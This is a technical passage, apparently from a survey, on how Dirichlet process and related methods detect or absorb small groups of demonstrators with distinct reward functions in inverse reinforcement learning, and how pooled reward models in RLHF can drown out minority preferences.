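*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) tests how much the theory matters in practice. It simulates 50 data sets of 500 observations and 50 of 10,000 from four two-dimensional normal distributions with shares of 44%, 30%, 25% and 1%. The three large groups overlap, while the 1% group is compact and far from the others. The hyperprior on α is exponential with mean 1.

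The Dirichlet process mixture tended to find too many clusters, especially in the larger data sets, but the excess was modest. In some data sets of 10,000, the most probable number of clusters was above four. The extra clusters were small and varied from one posterior draw to the next.

The reported number of groups depended much more on how the analyst turned those draws into one answer. Summaries are necessary because a sampler rarely returns to the same partition. Wade and Ghahramani (2019), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, took 10,000 draws for a data set of 82 galaxies and obtained 9,636 different partitions. The usual approach is to choose a loss function, which measures how far a proposed partition is from the true one, and report the partition with the smallest expected loss. Two common choices are:

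- Binder's loss, which counts the pairs of observations that one partition puts together and the other separates;
- variation of information, which is H(c) + H(ĉ) − 2I(c, ĉ), where H is the entropy of a partition's cluster sizes and I is the information that the two partitions share.

They can give very different numbers of clusters:

| Data | True groups | Binder's loss | Variation of information |
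|---|---|---|---|
| Wade and Ghahramani, 200 simulated points | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Wade and Ghahramani, 1,600 simulated points | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| Wade and Ghahramani, 82 galaxies | unknown | 7 | 3 |
| Chaumeny and colleagues, gene activity in 3,005 cells | 7 | 9 to 36 | 8 to 9 |

The ranges in the last row come from different methods of searching for the best partition. In all 50 simulated data sets of 10,000 observations, the summary based on variation of information produced four clusters, presumably including the 1% group. A summary based on an adjusted measure of agreement between pairs produced 161 clusters in one of those data sets.

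Binder's loss penalizes splitting a group only lightly. If a hundred demonstrations truly form two equal groups, Binder's loss is slightly lower for reporting a hundred singletons than for reporting one cluster. Variation of information is much higher for the singletons, at 5.6 bits compared with 1 bit for the single cluster. In Wade and Ghahramani's simulations, the extra clusters under Binder's loss contained observations on the border between groups. Similarly, a demonstrator who falls between two reward types could appear to have a third.

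Standard accuracy scores hardly reflect this problem. For the gene data, the Dirichlet process mixture gave between 8 and 36 clusters depending on the summary, while agreement with the known cell types stayed between 0.35 and 0.38.

No summary corrected for a model whose clusters had the wrong shape. When Chaumeny and colleagues used clusters that could not represent correlated measurements, the summary based on variation of information usually gave seven groups instead of four, because the model needed several clusters to cover one real group. A wrong model of how people choose could create false reward types in the same way.

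### Five real drivers in a hundred

Suppose a data set of 100 drives includes five from a real minority, each carrying 6 nats of evidence, about as much as thirteen gaps provide, with the other figures as in the running example. The evidence totals 30 nats and the two penalties total 25.7, so the exact split has odds of 74 to 1 over the merged partition. Summing over partitions gives a 99% probability that a second type exists, and each of the five drives has a 93% probability of being in the small cluster. By the limit above, at most 0.3% of data sets with only one type of drive would contain a false group of five this convincing.

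Whether the group survives then depends on the clean-up step:

| Clean-up step | The five drives |
|---|---|
| Drop clusters with fewer than ten members | Deleted |
| Merge–truncate–merge, c = 1 | Merged with the majority |
| Merge–truncate–merge, c = 0.4 | Kept |
| Hierarchical clustering with a 1% limit | Merged with the majority |
| Binder's loss, equal costs | Kept |
| Variation of information | Kept |

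A size cut-off removes small clusters without considering the evidence that they are real. Miller and Harrison object that pruning them abandons the model, and that it is unclear what model would justify the result. In their example, population geneticists use Dirichlet process mixtures to study animals such as the impala, one of whose two subspecies has become rare through drought, poaching and the spread of farming. A high enough cut-off would remove the rare subspecies, which conservationists need to find.

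Ascolani's result for Dirichlet process mixtures offers some guidance on where to set a cut-off. Under this result, at most roughly √N observations fall outside the true types' main clusters, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of N. A cut-off of that order keeps every type with a fixed share of the population once N is large enough. At N = 100, however, it is about ten demonstrations, more than the running example needs to separate a minority.

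Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019), in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, proposed merge–truncate–merge, which also considers how far apart the components are. In its simplest form, it does the following to each posterior draw:

1. Merge components whose parameters are within a distance ω of each other. Here ω is the rate at which the posterior closes in on the true mixture as the data grow.
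2. Remove any component whose weight is at most cω, or whose weight multiplied by its distance from a larger component is at most cω.
3. Add the weight of each removed component to the nearest one that remains.

Guha and colleagues prove that this recovers the true number of components in large samples if the model is correct. But as *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) points out, they give no explicit way to choose the constant c. If ω is about 1/√N, or 0.1 here, a group with a 5% share survives only if c is below 0.5. With 10,000 drives, a group with the same share survives for any c below 5, provided that the two rewards are at least one unit apart.

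The hierarchical method in the table keeps two clusters apart only if their members almost never share a cluster (by default, in no more than 1% of draws). Each of the five drives is in the majority's cluster in 7% of draws, so the method merges the five with the majority. In simulations by Chaumeny and colleagues, the method found the right number of groups in all 50 of the larger data sets, but the small group in those data sets was so far from the others that its members would hardly ever have joined them.

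Both loss functions keep the five as a separate cluster because the posterior clearly favours one. But at 5 nats per drive, each of the five is in the new cluster in fewer than half of the draws, so minimising either loss gives a single cluster. Binder's loss lets the analyst change this by setting different penalties for wrongly joining a pair and wrongly separating one. The five become a separate cluster once the penalty for wrongly joining is about 1.3 times the penalty for wrongly separating. If it is more than six times as large, the five are also separated from one another.

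### Does the same group keep returning?

A false cluster is more likely than a real one to change its membership from one posterior draw to the next. In the example with 6 nats per drive, the small cluster contains exactly the same five drives in 73% of draws, and four of those five in another 22%. The analyst should therefore count how often these drives appear together and apart from the majority, which is more informative than counting the draws with any second cluster. Several runs from different starting points are also necessary, because a sampler can stay near one partition for a long time.

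*CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) checks whether clusters keep a recognisable identity from draw to draw. The procedure takes the draws with the most common number of clusters, K, pools the parameters of all their clusters, and sorts them into K groups. If the clusters are distinct, each draw supplies exactly one member of every group. The proportion of draws that fail this test, called the non-permutation rate, is high when the model has too many clusters or the clusters overlap heavily.

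The user can choose which features of a cluster to compare. For reward learning, action probabilities are safer to compare than reward weights, since very different weights can produce identical behaviour.

A high rate does not prove that a small group is spurious. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues show that small clusters have more diffuse posteriors because fewer observations determine their parameters. If most draws have one cluster, the procedure can also discard the minority before the test begins. When no number of clusters clearly dominates, Malsiner-Walli and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each number that the data support.

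More fundamentally, a stable cluster can still be spurious. Five drivers from the majority group who happened to wait at most of their gaps could form the same cluster in nearly every draw. The draws are all based on one set of recordings, so we cannot tell from them whether these people would drive that way again.

### New drives from the same people

Further demonstrations can answer that question. Suppose each of the five drivers makes one more drive with eleven gaps. Whether the drivers belong to the minority or the majority, the new drives together favour their own group's reward over the other group's by an average of 25 nats. The total favours the wrong group's reward in only about one in 8,000 cases.

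In practice, the analyst has only an estimate of the small cluster's reward. With four weights to learn from five drives, errors in that estimate reduce the 5 nats that each new drive provides by only roughly 0.4 nats.

The new drives must be left out of the clustering. The original drives put these five people in the small cluster, so they would favour its reward even if the group were spurious. If the data already include several drives per person, the analyst can hold out one from each person. The check assumes that a person's reward type stays the same between drives.

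### Simulating a population with one reward

An analyst who cannot return to the demonstrators can use simulation to estimate how often the procedure finds a spurious group. The analyst fits one reward function to all the data, generates a few hundred data sets from it with the same number and length of demonstrations, and analyses each with the same prior, sampler and summary. If 15% of these data sets yield a cluster as large and stable as the one in the real data, the original cluster is weak evidence of a second type.

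Yang and colleagues ran a small version of this test on 300 points from a single normal distribution, with α = 1. The ratio of the probabilities of successive numbers of clusters fell more slowly than 1/s², so the posterior still gave noticeable weight to extra clusters.

Adding five simulated minority demonstrations to each data set gives the other error rate, the share of real groups that the procedure misses. Both rates come from simulated people who choose as the model assumes. If real people make different kinds of mistakes, the simulation will not reproduce the false groups those mistakes create.

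### Putting a price on each error

No cut-off removes false groups without also removing some real ones, so the analyst has to decide how much each error matters. If reporting a false group is 20 times as bad as missing a real one, the posterior odds that the group is real should be at least 20 to 1 before the analyst reports it. If missing a real group is four times as bad as reporting a false one, odds of 1 to 4 are enough.

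The table applies such rules to the five drivers with thirteen gaps each, allowing for random variation in their driving. A group counts as missed when the odds of the exact split against the merged partition are lower than the rule requires.

| Required odds | Real groups of five missed | Data sets of one type with a false group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | at most 84% |
| 1 to 1 | 28% | at most 21% |
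| 20 to 1 | 38% | at most 1.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 49% | at most 0.2% |

Requiring odds of 20 to 1 instead of even odds lowers the upper limit on false groups by a factor of 20, but misses another tenth of the real ones. A rule that drops clusters with fewer than ten members misses every real group of five and still keeps any false cluster of ten or more.

If the odds are close to even, the choice can wait. Five more drives will usually settle it with a smaller loss than either error would cause.

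## What experiments with demonstrators show

Almost every published experiment on learning several reward functions at once uses the same number of demonstrations from each reward type. These experiments test whether a method can separate types that behave differently, but not how rare a type can be before the method misses it. A literature search found no experiment that combined a Dirichlet process or Pitman–Yor prior with deliberately unequal groups.

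### Absorption and splintering in the first experiments

Choi and Kim first tested their model on an eight-by-eight grid where some regions carried positive or negative rewards. They generated between 2 and 12 trajectories of 40 steps from each of three reward functions. With only a few trajectories per reward function, the model grouped them poorly, and the rewards it inferred were about as accurate as those from fitting every trajectory separately. Grouping and reward accuracy both improved with more trajectories. Because all three groups grew together, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of having a small group from the effect of having little data overall.

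In a second test, three simulated drivers each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. Two liked to drive fast, one in the left lane and the other in the right, while the third drove slowly and ran into other cars. Over ten data sets, the model with a normal base measure found an average of 3.1 clusters and put almost every trajectory in the right one. Three demonstrations per driver were enough partly because the groups were the same size. At α = 1, separating three demonstrations from three others lowers the log prior probability by 3.4 nats, while separating three from 97 lowers it by 13.1. Choi and Kim don't give the value of α they used.

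The highway results also suggest that merging different types of driver does more harm than fitting each trajectory separately. Choi and Kim measured how much value a driver would lose if a system acted on the learned reward instead of the driver's own. Separate fitting lost 0.52 on average, compared with 0.36 for their model. The expectation–maximisation algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, with a limit of three clusters, used only 2.2 on average and lost 4.53. Some of that loss may have come from the algorithm's tendency to settle on poor solutions rather than from merging.

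The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different styles each supplied three games. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the fourth player avoided both. The model assigned their games to these clusters:

| Player | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
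| Coin collector | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Avoids both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model put one of the coin collector's games in the expert's cluster and one of the enemy killer's games in a cluster by itself. Choi and Kim count only the first as a mistake, and the learned rewards give some support for that. The weight on killing an enemy is +1.00 in the expert's reward and −0.81 in the coin collector's, so the model got the sign of that preference wrong for the misplaced game. A simulated player killed 3.1 enemies on average under the expert's reward and 1.6 under the coin collector's.

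The splintered game fared better. Its cluster has weights of +1.00 for killing enemies and −0.42 for collecting coins, which match the signs of the enemy killer's main cluster (+1.00 and −1.00). Simulated players collected about the same number of coins under either reward. The data set has twelve games and only one example of each error, so these results illustrate the two errors but don't measure how often they occur.

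### Later methods, still with equal groups

Later methods kept the idea of Dirichlet process clustering but changed how they learn the rewards. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) combines the Chinese restaurant rule with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which makes a trajectory's probability rise exponentially with its total reward. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network for the reward, with most layers shared by all types. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines clustering and reward learning into a single optimisation problem, which penalises spreading the demonstrations over many clusters and does not include α. Katupilla and Lakshminath returned to Choi and Kim's model in 2026.

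| Experiment | Types | Demonstrations of each | α | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasekaran and colleagues, grid | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rajasekaran and colleagues, driving on a grid | 2 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Rajasekaran and colleagues, simulated robot cars | 2 | 25 | 3 | 5, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members |
| Arora and colleagues, robot sorting onions | 2 | Not stated | None | 2 in most runs, 1 in a few |
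| Bighashdel and colleagues, coloured grids | 3 | 16 | Varied | Fewer at low α, more at high α |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, coloured grid | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2, with every member correct |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, coloured grid | 3 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 3 on one grid, unstable on another |

In the tests with 10, 16 or 25 demonstrations of each type, separating two types requires between 1.2 and 1.4 nats of evidence per demonstration. Separating ten demonstrations from ninety requires 3.3 nats from each of the ten. A method can therefore succeed in all of these tests with demonstrations that carry too little information to reveal a 10% minority. The test with one trajectory per type is even easier, because the method only has to keep three trajectories apart.

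The robot-car experiment is the most relevant one for anyone who finds a small cluster in real data. Rajasekaran and colleagues planned two driving styles, aggressive and evasive, but ten of the fifty demonstrations fell into clusters that matched neither. They attribute this to the steering rule that generated the drives, which did not consistently follow any reward function, and they consider setting such drives aside a strength of the method. But clusters of four and five are about the size at which a real minority can first be detected in the running example. The prior also gives little reason to suspect these extra clusters, since α = 3 implies about nine clusters among fifty demonstrations.

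Overlapping behaviour can also hide a large group. Katupilla and Lakshminath used three types of demonstrator, who liked red, blue or black objects, and each type supplied a third of the data. The first grid had no blue objects, so the blue-lovers could only avoid red and often behaved like the black-lovers. On a second grid with all three colours, the sampler found three clusters for a while, then kept merging the blue-lovers with the black-lovers, although the paper's abstract reports three clusters in every run. Only one of the twenty random grids they checked contained all three colours, so it would help to calculate D for the actual environment before generating demonstrations.

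The experiments differ in how much α affected the results. Rajasekaran and colleagues got similar results for values from 3 to 10, and Katupilla and Lakshminath could not improve their three-type assignments by raising it from 5 to 15. Bighashdel and colleagues learned worse rewards when α was below 0.5 or above 1. Raising α from 3 to 10 increases the log odds of one extra cluster by only 1.2 nats, which matters little when each type has 25 informative demonstrations. Bighashdel and colleagues' demonstrations on the coloured grids were only eight steps long, so the prior probably had more influence.

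The number of passes a sampler makes through the data can matter as much as the prior. With two types and α = 5, Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler assigned every trajectory correctly after 500 passes. A 300-pass run at the same α produced three clusters and an assignment score of 0.46.

### The few tests with unequal groups

In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) varied the group sizes. Their method fits a fixed number of reward types by expectation–maximisation, so it has no prior over partitions. They simulated travellers crossing a map with lanes of different materials, such as water or grass, and each type of traveller preferred one material. The types' shares fell geometrically. In the most uneven setting, three types would have shares of 51%, 31% and 18%.

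The method learned accurate rewards in these tests and correctly gave the rarer types less weight. It worked well when it started from a clustering that put each trajectory in a single group. Starting from a Gaussian mixture, which splits trajectories between groups, made it especially sensitive to unequal group sizes.

An 18% minority is an easy test. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, eighteen demonstrations in a hundred would have a net support of 36 nats at D = 5. The experiment shows that reward learning can succeed despite moderate imbalance, but it doesn't cover the range where absorption becomes likely.

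Snoswell and colleagues also analysed taxi trips in Porto, which may contain a real majority and minority. They chose three types after a preliminary clustering of the trips, and trained on 1,000 trips at a time. Between 85% and 90% of drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits. The remaining reward functions favoured other roads or parts of the city, such as the eastern suburbs. The drivers' true types are unknown, so the analysis can't show how many smaller groups the method missed.

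Zhu and colleagues weighted every combination of reward and temperature equally in their main recovery tests, and examined zero and small weights in a supplement. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the Bayesian information criterion selected the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of samples.

The criterion would not make a rare type much easier to find in the running example. With four reward weights and N = 100, its penalty for a second type is 9.2 nats, far less than the partition penalty. But the criterion compares likelihoods that already sum over possible memberships, so the evidence for a second type is weaker too. If each demonstration provides exactly 5 nats of evidence, the criterion starts to favour a second type at about six or seven minority demonstrations, almost the same threshold as under the Dirichlet process.

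*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) fixes the number of reward functions but lets the active one change at every step of a demonstration. A rare reward could therefore govern 2% of each demonstrator's steps instead of all the steps of 2% of demonstrators. Counting demonstrators would then be the wrong way to judge whether such a model could find that reward.

### Planting a minority of known size

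An analyst can find out what a particular data set could reveal by planting simulated demonstrators in it:

1. Fit the majority's reward to the real data and choose a minority reward that differs from it in some way that matters. Simulate the minority and average the log-likelihood ratio to obtain D.
2. Replace m randomly chosen real demonstrations with simulated minority ones of the same length and with the same starting states.
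3. Hide the labels and refit the model with the same sampler and summary that the real analysis uses.
4. Repeat this with new random draws for each combination of m, D and prior. A hundred repeats estimate an 80% success rate to within about 4 percentage points (one standard error).

Replacing demonstrations keeps N fixed, whereas adding them would raise the partition penalty. To vary D, the analyst can change the strength of the minority's preference. In the driving example with eleven gaps, a weight of 0.5 on waiting gives 3.0 nats, 1 gives 5.1, and 2 gives 9.1. The analyst can also change the length of the drives, but then the real drives must change length too, for instance by being cut short.

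Because real people do not follow the softmax exactly, varying η among the simulated demonstrators makes the test somewhat more realistic. The real data may contain an undiscovered minority, so the analyst should include runs with m = 0 for comparison.

Each run needs three scores:

- **Detection.** Does the analysis report a cluster made up mostly of planted demonstrations?
- **Assignment.** What share of the planted demonstrations are in that cluster, and what share of its members did the analyst plant?
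- **Usable reward.** How much value would the planted demonstrators lose if a system acted on the cluster's reward? Dividing by their loss under the majority's reward gives 0 for a reward as good as their own and 1 for one that serves them no better than absorption.

The third score must cover the minority alone. Choi and Kim averaged the loss over all trajectories, which hides a small group's loss. Snoswell and colleagues matched learned rewards to true ones to minimize the total loss, but they also weighted each type by its share of the population. If absorption raises the loss of each member of a 5% minority by 10 points, either average rises by only 0.5 points. The matching is still useful when the numbers of learned and true rewards differ, if the analyst reports the minority's loss separately.

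Good overall fit cannot replace these scores. In Snoswell and colleagues' main experiment, solutions from random starting points fitted new data almost as well as those from the better starting points (average negative log-likelihood of 20.05 against 19.65), but their reward error was higher (6.75 against 3.70).

The test can also distinguish a sampler that fails to find the group from a posterior that does not favour it. Some runs should start with everyone in one cluster and others with the planted group already separate. If the group is merged even in the runs where it started separate, longer runs won't help, and the analyst needs more informative demonstrations or a different prior. If the two sets of runs keep producing different clusterings, at least one set has not converged, and split–merge moves may help.

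### Reporting the smallest group the data could reveal

The result of the test is the smallest planted group that the analysis finds in, say, 80% of runs. The table shows what such a result might look like, calculated for the driving example with N = 100, a known majority reward and a reward cost of 6 nats. A group counts as found when the exact split scores higher than the merged partition, which is a stricter standard than detection alone.

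| Gaps per drive | D | Dirichlet process, α = 1 | With a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior | Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = 1 | Powered process, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 11 | 5.1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 22 | 10.2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The choice of prior changes the size of the smallest detectable group by at most three drivers, while the length of the drives changes it from 17 to 2. An analyst with eleven gaps per drive and α = 1 could report: "We found one reward type. If eight or more of the 100 drivers had preferred waiting this strongly, we would have separated them at least 80% of the time." A group of five would be separated only about 46% of the time, so finding a single type is weak evidence that no such group exists.

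Claims about the wider population must also allow for chance in who takes part. With eleven gaps per drive and a random sample of 100, a type must make up about 9% of the population for there to be an 80% chance that the sample includes enough of its members and the analysis separates them. The analysis would find a type with a 5% share less than half the time.

These limits apply only to the preference the analyst planted. The analyst should therefore plant several kinds of minority, including any that people who know the population consider plausible, and report a separate limit for each.

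## Whose preferences are learned when a small group is absorbed

When the posterior absorbs a small group, the system fits one reward function to everyone and acts on it. Suppose 100 people each choose once between two options, A and B. Ninety-four of them pick A with probability 0.9, and the other six pick it with probability 0.1. The average probability of picking A is 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.852. Under the softmax with η = 1, the log odds of a choice equal the difference in reward. For the majority, A's reward is 2.20 units higher than B's, while for the minority it is 2.20 units lower. In the reward function fitted to everyone, A's reward is 1.75 units higher than B's.

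A policy that maximises the fitted reward always picks A, just as it would if the six had never taken part. Each of the six loses 2.20 units on every choice the system makes for them, but the average loss over all 100 people is 0.13 units. The policy would not change until the minority made up half the group.

The fitted reward does not show that a minority exists, because a hundred people of a single type who picked A 85.2% of the time would produce the same fit. If the analyst samples people at random and records one choice from each, the two populations also produce the same distribution of choices, so no clustering method could tell them apart.

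The fitted difference also barely reflects how strongly the minority prefers B. If the six always chose B, the pooled rate would fall only from 0.852 to 0.846, and the fitted difference from 1.75 to 1.70. Their preference for B could then be 35 units, which would give B the higher average reward across all 100 people, but the policy would still always pick A.

A policy that samples from the softmax instead of maximising would pick B 14.8% of the time, compared with 10% under the majority's reward alone. Training may remove even this small influence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour. Doubling the fitted reward before sampling cuts B's share from 14.8% to 2.9%.

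### Pooled rewards in language models

Most research on this problem concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards responses that score well. The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the softmax with two actions, so each comparison is like a single-step demonstration.

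Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that one reward cannot fit groups with different preferences, even with unlimited data. The learned reward parameters differ from a group's own by at least

ε(1 − p) / (4B),

where p is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and B limits the size of the features. The bound rises as the share falls, but slowly. Going from a 10% share to a 5% share raises 1 − p only from 0.90 to 0.95, because a 10% group already has little influence on the fit.

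The paper's experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups, and trained one reward model on different mixtures of them. The model's accuracy at predicting each group's choices was:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Accuracy was already below chance for a group with a third of the data, so a single reward can predict a group's preferences poorly even when the group isn't rare. The failure is also easy to miss, because a test set with the same 10:1 mixture as the training data would give an overall accuracy of about 0.69, the same as that of the model trained on equal groups.

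*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that general-purpose reward models also match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective is not enough to correct this.

With more than two options, a pooled reward favours compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their survey that, with enough data and a flexible model, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The pooled reward ranks medium summaries first, although long and short ones both have a higher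 average reward.

Many developers also reduce several annotators' answers to a majority vote before training. In the example with options A and B, taking the majority answer of three random people raises the rate for A from 0.852 to 0.941. The fitted difference becomes 2.77 units, a stronger preference for A than anyone has, since even the majority group's own difference is 2.20.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied what this kind of aggregation discards. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants rated the three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard at least one response that most raters accepted.

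This result is weaker evidence of distinct groups than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if every rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers from a coherent local or cultural viewpoint.

### Methods that keep more than one reward

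Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy sorts people into a fixed number of groups by expectation–maximisation, fits a reward to each group, and trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In their test it sorted every user correctly, but the two groups were the same size, as in most of the experiments with demonstrators.

Small groups remain a problem even when the analyst knows who belongs to them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that the max–min method needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority did roughly as well as the majority. A smaller group has too little data to train a reliable reward model of its own. The paper's alternative uses the whole data set to learn features common to all groups, and learns only a few weights for each group.

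On prompts from film reviews, with a 1% minority, the shared features raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On mathematics problems, the shared features raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.137 to 0.288, but did slightly worse than separate rewards at shares of 15% and 20%, presumably because the larger minorities had enough data of their own.

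Sharing reward weights across clusters could also help a Dirichlet process model find small groups. If clusters share three of the four weights, the threshold in the running example falls from six demonstrations to three. This works only if the groups agree on those weights.

*PAFO* (2026) also starts with known groups. It trains a reward model on everyone's data, which mostly learns the majority's preferences, and then trains it further on each minority's data. *MiCRo* (2025) needs no group labels. It treats the groups as hidden and fits a mixture of K reward models whose mixture weights depend on the prompt.

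Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a small set of weighted reward functions without dividing people into groups. They learn the functions so that, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. On four data sets, two to four functions were enough to match the spread of opinion better than any single deterministic reward could. The functions need not correspond to real groups, because many different mixtures of people produce the same shares.

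A good match on average can still leave out a small group. Suppose 6% of people disagree with everyone else on every comparison. A set containing only the majority's reward function then has a mean squared error of 0.06², or 0.0036, so it would meet a target of 0.01. The paper also proves that removing "outlier" reward functions worsens the match by only a limited amount. This minority's reward function would be an outlier by the paper's definition.

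*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the setting of demonstrators. Its simulated users compare trajectories in control tasks, including highway driving, where speed, lane and collisions matter. The method finds the main directions in which preferred trajectories differ from rejected ones, then uses a few comparisons from each new user to weight those directions. It keeps each direction and its reverse, so it can represent a driver who wants the opposite of what most people want. People with a rare preference don't need to form a group in the original data, as long as one of the learned directions describes that preference.

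| Method | Needs groups first? | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | No, it learns a preset number of groups with the rewards | Comparisons linked by person |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Yes | Group labels |
| *PAFO* | Yes | Group labels |
| *MiCRo* | No, it learns hidden groups with the rewards | Comparisons with their prompts |
| Halpern and colleagues, pairwise calibration | No | Several people's answers to each comparison |
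| Kalra and colleagues | No | Anonymous comparisons, then a few answers from each new user |

### The argument over representation

One view is that a system can't represent a group it fails to detect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging suppresses minority viewpoints, and that a person in the minority on several dimensions gets a model that is wrong on all of them. The detection threshold determines which groups are absorbed into the average. The analyst's choices, such as how long to record each person and how wide to make the base measure, change that threshold and therefore affect representation, even if the analyst made them for convenience.

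Separating a small group under the posterior also takes far more evidence than would justify a separate estimate if the group's members were known. In the one-weight driving example, with a known group of six drivers among 100, a separate estimate of the group's preference is more accurate on average than the pooled one once its weight differs from the majority's by about 0.3, or roughly 0.09 nats per drive. Separating the same six without knowing who they are requires about 4.8 nats per drive in the running example. Between these values, the six would be better off with their own reward, but the posterior favours merging them.

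The opposing view is that a weakly supported group may be noise. In the example with options A and B, an average of 14.8 people choose B, and 9.4 of them are majority members acting against their usual preference. An analyst who treated every choice of B as a sign of different values would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

Some models treat persistent dissent as unreliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a shared reward and a reliability between −1 and 1 for each worker. A worker with reliability −1 tends to choose the opposite of what the shared reward favours. With a shared preference of 2.20 units for A, such a worker picks A 10% of the time, the same rate as a member of the minority. Telling whether a person is unreliable or wants something different therefore takes more than one kind of choice, and is possible if the person agrees with the majority on some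 kinds and consistently disagrees on others.

Splitting also leaves less data for estimating each group's preferences. If an analyst wrongly separates six of 100 drivers who all share one preference, the standard error of the six's estimated weight rises from 0.07 to 0.28. The standard error for the other 94 rises by only 3%, so the harm falls mainly on the six, although many unnecessary splits would harm everyone. Recovering many groups at once is also difficult. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that its mixture model failed to recover known parameters when many components had highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated.

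Finding a group also doesn't settle how much weight it should have. If the analyst averages rewards over people, A still wins in the two-option example, by 1.93 units. The max–min rule could give B much more weight, but its answer depends on the baseline level of each group's rewards, which behaviour does not reveal. Adding ten units to the minority's reward for both options changes none of its choices, but it makes the majority the worse-off group, so max–min always picks A. Subtracting ten units makes it always pick B. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that only weighted sums of rewards avoid this problem, and they regard the plain average as the natural choice.

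Another option is voting. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a reward model for each person and has a "jury" of these models vote on candidate responses. In simulations, the jury's membership and the voting rule both changed the outcome substantially. Six dissenting jurors in a hundred would still lose a majority vote between two options, although detecting the group would let anyone who audits the vote see their dissent.

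Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right treatment of disagreement depends on what annotators are for:

- If they extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, disagreement is error. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, counted agreement with its researchers below 75% against prospective annotators.
- If they provide evidence about what a population prefers, the spread of opinion is part of what the designers want to measure.
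- If they have authority as representatives of the public, the system must treat them fairly, although majority rule may still be a fair way to decide.

Absorbing a small group is harmless under the first role and a measurement error under the second. Under the third, it excludes some people from the decision before anyone has chosen a decision rule. An analyst who wants to learn what a population values therefore has good reason to look for small groups, even if the final policy follows the majority.

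### Collecting more revealing data

The most direct remedy is to make each demonstration more informative, which does not require longer recordings. If the types of driver differ in how they respond to gaps in traffic, doubling the number of gaps on the route has the same effect as doubling the length of the drive.

The analyst should choose such situations before seeing what people do in them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead keeps the comparisons on which a known minority disagrees with a general reward model. This is reasonable when the group is known, but in an unlabelled crowd the same filter would also keep the majority's mistakes, which account for most of the B choices in the two-option example.

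Another remedy is to recruit more people from places where a minority is likely to live. Suppose people with one reward type make up 2% of a population, and all of them live in a region that holds a tenth of the population. A random sample of 100 contains two of them on average, which is too few to separate. If half the sample comes from that region, the average rises to ten, and the net support for a separate group rises from −5.2 to +11.3 nats.

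The analyst must then correct the shares, because the sample overstates the minority's size. Giving each person from the region a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of 1.8 returns the minority's share to 2%. The analyst should apply these weights after clustering. Multiplying each log-likelihood by its weight during clustering would reduce the evidence from the ten demonstrations from 50 nats to 10, and the posterior would absorb them again.

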